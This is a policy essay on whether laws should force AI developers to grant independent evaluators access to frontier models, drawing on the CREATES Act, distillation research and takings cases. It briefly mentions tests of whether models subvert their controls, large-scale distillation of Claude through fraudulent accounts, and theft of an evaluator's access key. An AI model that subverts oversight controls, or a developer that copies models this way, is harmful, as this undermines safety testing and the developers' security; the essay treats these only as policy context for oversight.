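None of the four federal proposals appears to give a rival the right to test another developer's model or to sue if the developer refuses. Under the July FRONTIER Act, even a licensed verification organisation has a claim to access only if a developer hires it, and it depends on public officials to enforce that access. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position might therefore be able to sue for compensation after a break-in, but this would not let it examine the model.

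One reason for this is that legislators want to protect the public from dangerous models, and a regulator can do that without handing a developer's secrets to a company that would profit from them. A regulator can also limit the number of testers, whereas an open right of access might bring demands from dozens of competitors, some mainly interested in distillation or in delaying a launch. There is also little sign that anyone has asked for such a right. The September coalition wanted independent audits and government standards, and rival developers can release their own models without testing anyone else's.

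Not all of these reasons apply to independent evaluators. A non-profit that sells no models gains no commercial advantage by delaying a developer's model, and licensing could establish its competence and security before it got access. Congress could let licensed organisations ask a court to enforce their access without extending that right to rivals. As the July bill stands, an attorney general who is busy or friendly with the developer can leave a refusal unpunished. Letting state attorneys general sue as well reduces that risk, because a developer would escape action only if all those who had opted in also failed to sue.

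## Whether the drug remedy would work for AI models

The CREATES Act helps competitors because a generic drugmaker needs the brand product to get its own version approved. An AI developer has no comparable need for a rival's model, so independent evaluators have a better claim to compelled access than rivals do. Much of the act could be adapted for evaluators, but some terms would have to change, especially the rule that lets the requester decide how much of the product it gets.

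### How the cases compare

| | Thalomid, Revlimid and Tracleer | Daraprim | OpenAI's use of Claude, 2025 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | Samples | Samples, through limits on resale | Ordinary access to Claude | Records beyond "one part of one model's training", according to Apollo |
| Why the requester wanted it | The FDA requires a comparison with the brand drug | The same | To compare Claude with its own models, and perhaps to help build them | To test whether models subvert their controls |
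| Likely commercial motive | Keeping out generics | Keeping out generics | Denying a competitor useful help | Protecting secrets and avoiding damaging findings |
| Stated reason | Safety rules and liability | No FDA safety programme to cite | Breach of contract | OpenAI disputes Apollo's account |
| Harm from refusal | Patients wait longer for a cheaper drug | At least 18 months' delay to competition | OpenAI learns less about Claude | The public learns less about a risk |

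In every case one company controls the only supply, and the requester can't see why it refuses. Delay also tends to favour the company. Celgene could keep asking Mylan for more information, and OpenAI can take its time deciding how much of its training Apollo may examine.

An AI developer's safety reasons for refusing access are harder to separate from its commercial ones than a drug maker's are. A stolen thalidomide tablet could injure someone and a generic could reduce Celgene's sales, but either could happen without the other. Judge Salas could therefore ask whether any safety concern remained once the FDA had approved Mylan's plans. Someone who distils Claude and publishes the copy creates a competitor and releases a model with weaker safeguards in the same act, and Anthropic could sincerely fear both results.

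The harm also falls on different people. A generic maker that wins samples can expect to profit from its product, so it has a reason to sue. A non-profit evaluator has less reason to sue, because access brings it more work and mostly benefits the public. A right that depends on private lawsuits may therefore go unused unless the evaluator can recover its legal costs and a public official can also sue.

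### Where the comparison breaks down

OpenAI did not need access to Claude in order to release GPT-5. But if a regulator approved new models by comparing them with existing ones, a small developer might need a competitor's model, much as Mylan needed Revlimid. No current American proposal appears to base approval on such comparisons.

The two industries also treat copying differently. To get a patent, a drug's inventor must publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly, and the law encourages others to copy the drug once the patent expires. A few thousand tablets reveal little that a chemist could not learn elsewhere, and the tests use them up. A frontier developer publishes much less about how it builds a model, and its secrets have no expiry date. The answers its model gives a tester remain useful after the test.

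*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews a decade of research on copying models through queries. In 2016, researchers copied simple models, including small neural networks, with a moderate number of queries. By 2020, others had copied language classifiers (models that sort text into categories) by sending them random text. The paper concludes that black-box access is enough to approximate or partly reconstruct a model. Many of the copied systems were far simpler than Claude, so these results don't show that an outsider could reproduce all of it, though a competitor might need only its programming ability.

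Time also matters more for AI models than for drugs. Daraprim had been on sale for more than 60 years when Vyera bought it, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. The CREATES Act allows about five months to obtain a drug with a restrictive REMS. At that pace, an evaluator might not get access to a model until its developer was about to replace it.

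A drug company loses control of a sample after shipping it, but an AI developer keeps running the model while an evaluator tests it. The developer can record what the evaluator does and cut off anyone who tries to steal the model, which makes access safer. It can also slow the connection or substitute a weaker version, so a law requiring access would have to regulate the service throughout the test.

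### A draft right of access

A right modelled on the CREATES Act might have the terms below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible requester | An evaluator with a public licence, independent of every frontier developer |
| Covered model and access level | Any frontier model that its developer has released or uses internally; black-box access by default, and deeper access if the test plan needs it |
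| Sufficient quantity | Whatever the evaluator decides its test plan needs, up to one billion tokens unless a regulator allows more |
| Price | The published API price, or the price of the developer's most similar released model |
| Security clearance | None for black-box access to a released model; otherwise a regulator decides within 30 days |
| Deadline | Working access within 7 days of the request or the clearance, whichever is later, for at least 20 business days |
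| Penalty | Up to the model's revenue from the deadline until access begins, or a fixed daily sum for an internal model |
| Defences | The developer has retired the model, already offers equivalent access, made an adequate offer that the evaluator ignored, or is dealing with a security breach |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes after giving the developer 20 business days to correct errors and request redactions |

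#### Requesters and models

The CREATES Act lets requesters certify themselves, which left Eisai to judge alone whether NewLife was developing a drug. If access to AI models worked the same way, a competitor could fund a friendly research group and collect the model's answers from it. Requiring requesters to hold a licence would make that harder. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. Tiers would suit an access right, because a university group that only sends prompts needs less security than one that reads a model's activations. But a licensing body could exclude critics, so rejected applicants would need written reasons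 and a right to appeal.

Because the act covers drugs with and without safety programmes, a brand company can't escape it by choosing how to distribute a drug. If an access right covered only released models, a developer could escape it by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. A developer could also supply a weaker version under the same name, so the request should specify the exact version, and the developer should keep that version available after an update. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access lets others repeat a result and prevents developers from reporting only their best runs. Evaluators could abuse the rule by demanding activations when prompts would be enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting "least privilege", a principle from other industries that limits auditors to the information their role requires.

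#### Quantity and price

*Teva v. Amicus* is a good argument for letting the tester set the quantity. But Cox's worry about excessive and repeated requests is more serious for models than for drugs, because a tester can use spare answers directly to train another model, while a generic maker would have to find a buyer for its spare tablets. A ceiling that a regulator can raise is a compromise between letting the tester decide and preventing excessive requests.

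The drug act's price limit does little to restrain a company like Vyera. Published API prices should work better as a limit because a developer that inflated them would lose ordinary customers. Developers would probably overcharge instead for services without a published price, such as the engineers' time needed to arrange white-box access. Some of that cost would be real because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, developers may lack staff with experience in securing outside access. A regulator could set a standard fee for this work.

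#### Clearance and deadlines

The FDA's authorizations took the safety decision away from the seller, and the agency doesn't seem to have become a bottleneck, but an AI regulator might. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release, but would let developers release them if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity. Under the draft right, an overloaded regulator would instead harm evaluators, because a developer could withhold deeper access until the regulator decided. Evaluators could still begin black-box tests of a released model in the meantime.

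The deadline has to apply to working access. Amicus delivered Teva's first two packs seven months late, but Teva could still use them. An AI developer could open an account on the seventh day but allow so few requests that the evaluator could not finish testing. The law would therefore need to set a minimum speed for that access, as the EU's regulation allows.

Evaluators could also misuse the timetable by requesting access just before a launch and pressing the developer to wait, but the draft right gives them no power to delay a release. This means a dangerous model could reach the public before the tests were finished, and only an approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act would prevent that.

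#### Penalties and defences

A penalty based on revenue suits AI models because it grows fastest in the first months after release, when testing matters most. If a model earned $10 million a day, a 30-day delay could cost the developer up to $300 million. A smaller maximum might be enough, because refusing an evaluator doesn't keep a cheaper copy off the market, as refusing a generic drug maker does. A penalty based on revenue would be zero for a model with no sales, so the draft right adds a daily sum. The penalty should also apply whether or not the evaluator has sued, to close the gap that probably let Amicus deliver late without a penalty.

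Someone might seek access mainly to win a large settlement. If the developer paid the penalty to the government and only legal costs to the evaluator, most of that incentive would disappear.

A developer might also cite a shortage of computing power, as Anthropic did when it cut Windsurf's access to Claude. The U.S. Code exempts some drugs in shortage, but only if they are on the FDA's list, so a brand company can't declare a shortage itself. An AI law should require similar outside evidence of a shortage. An order of one billion tokens should be small for a company with millions of users.

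The CREATES Act has no defence based on danger, but an AI law needs a temporary one. If attackers stole an evaluator's access key, as happened to METR, the developer should be able to disable the key immediately. But a developer could also claim a breach to stop a test that was going badly, so it should have to send its evidence to the regulator within a few days and restore access once the breach is over. The act's protection for sellers could easily be extended to AI developers, so that they would not be liable if a careless evaluator leaked a method of attack.

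#### Publication

The drug act has no rule on publishing test results, because the generic maker submits them to the FDA. It also created no public record of requests, so its effects are hard to measure. An AI law could require a register with the date of each request, the access the evaluator sought and the access it received.

OpenAI's faulty jailbreak grader showed that developers need a chance to respond before evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured process for correcting factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Developers would probably abuse this process by redacting too much, as critics may suspect Anthropic did with METR's report. The regulator should therefore receive the unredacted report and settle disputes over redactions.

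### What a billion tokens would buy

Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks and runs each one 10 times, because a model's answers vary. Each run uses 200,000 tokens, and the developer charges $10 per million. These figures are illustrative:

500 × 10 × 200,000 = 1,000,000,000 tokens

1,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $10,000

That is about the price of 13 Daraprim tablets. The staff who design the tasks and read the results would cost far more, so the price of tokens would not be the main obstacle for most evaluators. It also would not discourage someone trying to copy the model.

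A limit of one billion tokens would stop only some copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers for each company come from AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. The table's last column shows the longest average exchange length that would fit within the limit.

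| Developer | Exchanges (at least) | Longest average exchange that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | About 6,700 tokens |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | About 290 tokens |
| MiniMax | 13 million | About 77 tokens |

MiniMax's campaign would almost certainly have exceeded the limit, because it targeted programming skills and 77 tokens is only a few lines of code. DeepSeek's campaign might have stayed well within the limit.

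Smaller collections can be useful too. *DistillGuard* (2026) warns that a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars may be enough to replicate a model's capabilities. It cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models from 2023 that gained substantial abilities from the outputs of closed ones. A few thousand ordinary answers would help OpenAI much less, since its own models can already produce similar ones. Answers to the hardest programming tasks might help it more.

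The risk also depends on more than the number of tokens. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), it depends on how many queries the copier can make, how much data it has, and what the interface returns or allows. Reasoning text and token probabilities can reveal more than a finished answer. The paper also examines whether a copier can write the opening words of the model's response. Anthropic wanted to do this when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025, so a developer can't remove every feature that helps a copier without hampering evaluators.

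The limit of one billion tokens would block some legitimate tests. At 500 tokens per answer, it allows two million answers. Finding a failure that occurs once in ten thousand attempts takes about 30,000 answers per prompt, so the evaluator could test only about 66 prompts. Testing 1,000 prompts would take 15 billion tokens and cost $150,000.

A determined copier could also avoid the official route by opening ordinary accounts or using another developer's model. When several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them may be enough for distillation, according to Just Security. One billion tokens therefore makes more sense as a threshold for closer review by a regulator than as a fixed limit. Keeping the model's answers on a secure system and recording who reads them would do more than a fixed limit to prevent evaluators from copying the model.

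### Three ways to organise the testing

A law could give rivals direct access, have a neutral body run the rivals' tests, or give access only to licensed evaluators.

| | Direct access for rivals | Rivals' tests run by a neutral body | Licensed evaluators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | High, since experienced staff can adapt tests as they go | High for fixed tests, lower when a surprising result needs more investigation | Potentially the highest with white-box access, if enough skilled people are available |
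| Secrecy | Weak, because a competitor sees the answers | Strong, because a rival sees only scores | Fairly strong, though staff may carry knowledge between developers |
| Independence | Weak, because a rival gains from bad results | Strong if developers don't control the body | Strong if developers neither choose nor directly pay the evaluator |
| Cost | Low for the public, but likely to cause expensive disputes | Moderate, with one team and one secure system | High, with several permanent expert teams and a licensing body |

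Direct access makes the best use of a rival's expertise. When a test gives an odd result, the engineers who wrote the test can look at the model's answers and try something else. But a rival that had used the law to get access would have less reason to be fair than OpenAI and Anthropic had when they agreed to test each other's models in 2025, and the developer would have more reason to obstruct the rival.

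A neutral body could run almost all the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other, and could keep a rival's test questions away from the developer. If five developers each tested all the others, they would need 20 separate access arrangements, while a neutral body would need five. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That seems plausible for a fixed set of tests, though the dispute over British access in September 2026 shows that governments have interests of their own.

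A rival that submitted 500 programming tasks could still learn from the scores where Claude was strong, even without seeing an answer. The body could reduce this problem by accepting only safety tests and publishing all the results at once. Encryption tools might eventually let outsiders run tests without exposing either the model or the questions, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

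Licensed evaluators are the best choice for deep access, because reading a model's activations or training records requires a long investigation by people who can keep secrets. But their independence depends on the terms of the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on all frontier developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would be one way to do both.

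Licensed evaluators could also run tests that rivals submit. This would draw on most of what competitors know without requiring a second organisation. Giving rivals direct access would mainly add the chance to follow up on surprising answers, which are also the answers they could learn the most from.

### Trade secrets and the takings objection

A developer could argue that compelled access takes its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property only for public use and with just compensation. The most relevant precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

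Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1978 statute let the agency use one company's data to assess a later applicant's product. The first company had exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. For most other data, the later applicant had to offer to pay the first company if the data had been submitted within the past 15 years. If the two could not agree on a price, either could start binding arbitration. A trial judge held the scheme unconstitutional because it gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

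The Supreme Court overturned that ruling. It agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that the result depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972**, the pesticide law promised nothing about confidentiality, so using the data was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking if Monsanto did not receive enough compensation.
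- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit its data anyway, so there was no taking.

The Court also held that the scheme served a public use, even though competitors benefited most directly, because it avoided duplicate research and made it easier to enter the market. Monsanto could claim compensation from the government for any taking, but it could not block the statute.

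This gives supporters of an access right a good reply. If the right applied only to models developed after it became law, developers would know the terms in advance. Black-box access to a released model would reveal little that the company doesn't already sell. Deeper access would expose secrets. The Court said that owners lose their property right in a secret when they disclose it to people with no duty to protect it, but licensed evaluators would have that duty.

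The pesticide scheme is also closer to the neutral body than to direct access for rivals. The EPA consulted Monsanto's data on a competitor's behalf, so the competitor did not have to see it. A separate provision let the public see safety data but normally kept manufacturing processes secret. An AI law could likewise make test results public while keeping the developer's training methods secret.

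The objection still has some force, because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for the data, whereas an American AI developer generally needs no licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, the Supreme Court declined to treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a similar benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A model that can help with cyberattacks is arguably more like a pesticide than like ordinary produce, but a court might disagree. A law that required approval before release would fit *Monsanto* better.

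Models that already exist are a harder case. The Court thought Monsanto had no firm expectation of secrecy before 1972, partly because pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation. That is less true of AI. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the Court even about pesticides, because a criminal statute already barred officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority.

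Compensation is another problem if rivals get access. The Court measured Monsanto's possible loss by the fall in the market value of its data. A $10,000 fee might be fair for an evaluator that deletes the model's answers after grading them, but it would cover only a small fraction of the developer's loss if a competitor used the answers to copy a valuable model.

Courts are now considering a similar argument about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI claims that this takes its trade secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge found the claim unlikely to succeed as the company had presented it, while accepting that details of datasets could in principle be trade secrets. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI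 (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the claim may be stronger because the law applies retroactively to models released since 2022. He also suggests that sending information to regulators, with limits on what they publish, reduces the risk of such a claim. An access right for licensed evaluators would have that advantage over AB 2013. But it could open a model's weights and training records to outsiders, which is far more intrusive than requiring a general summary, so a win for California would not settle whether such a right was constitutional.
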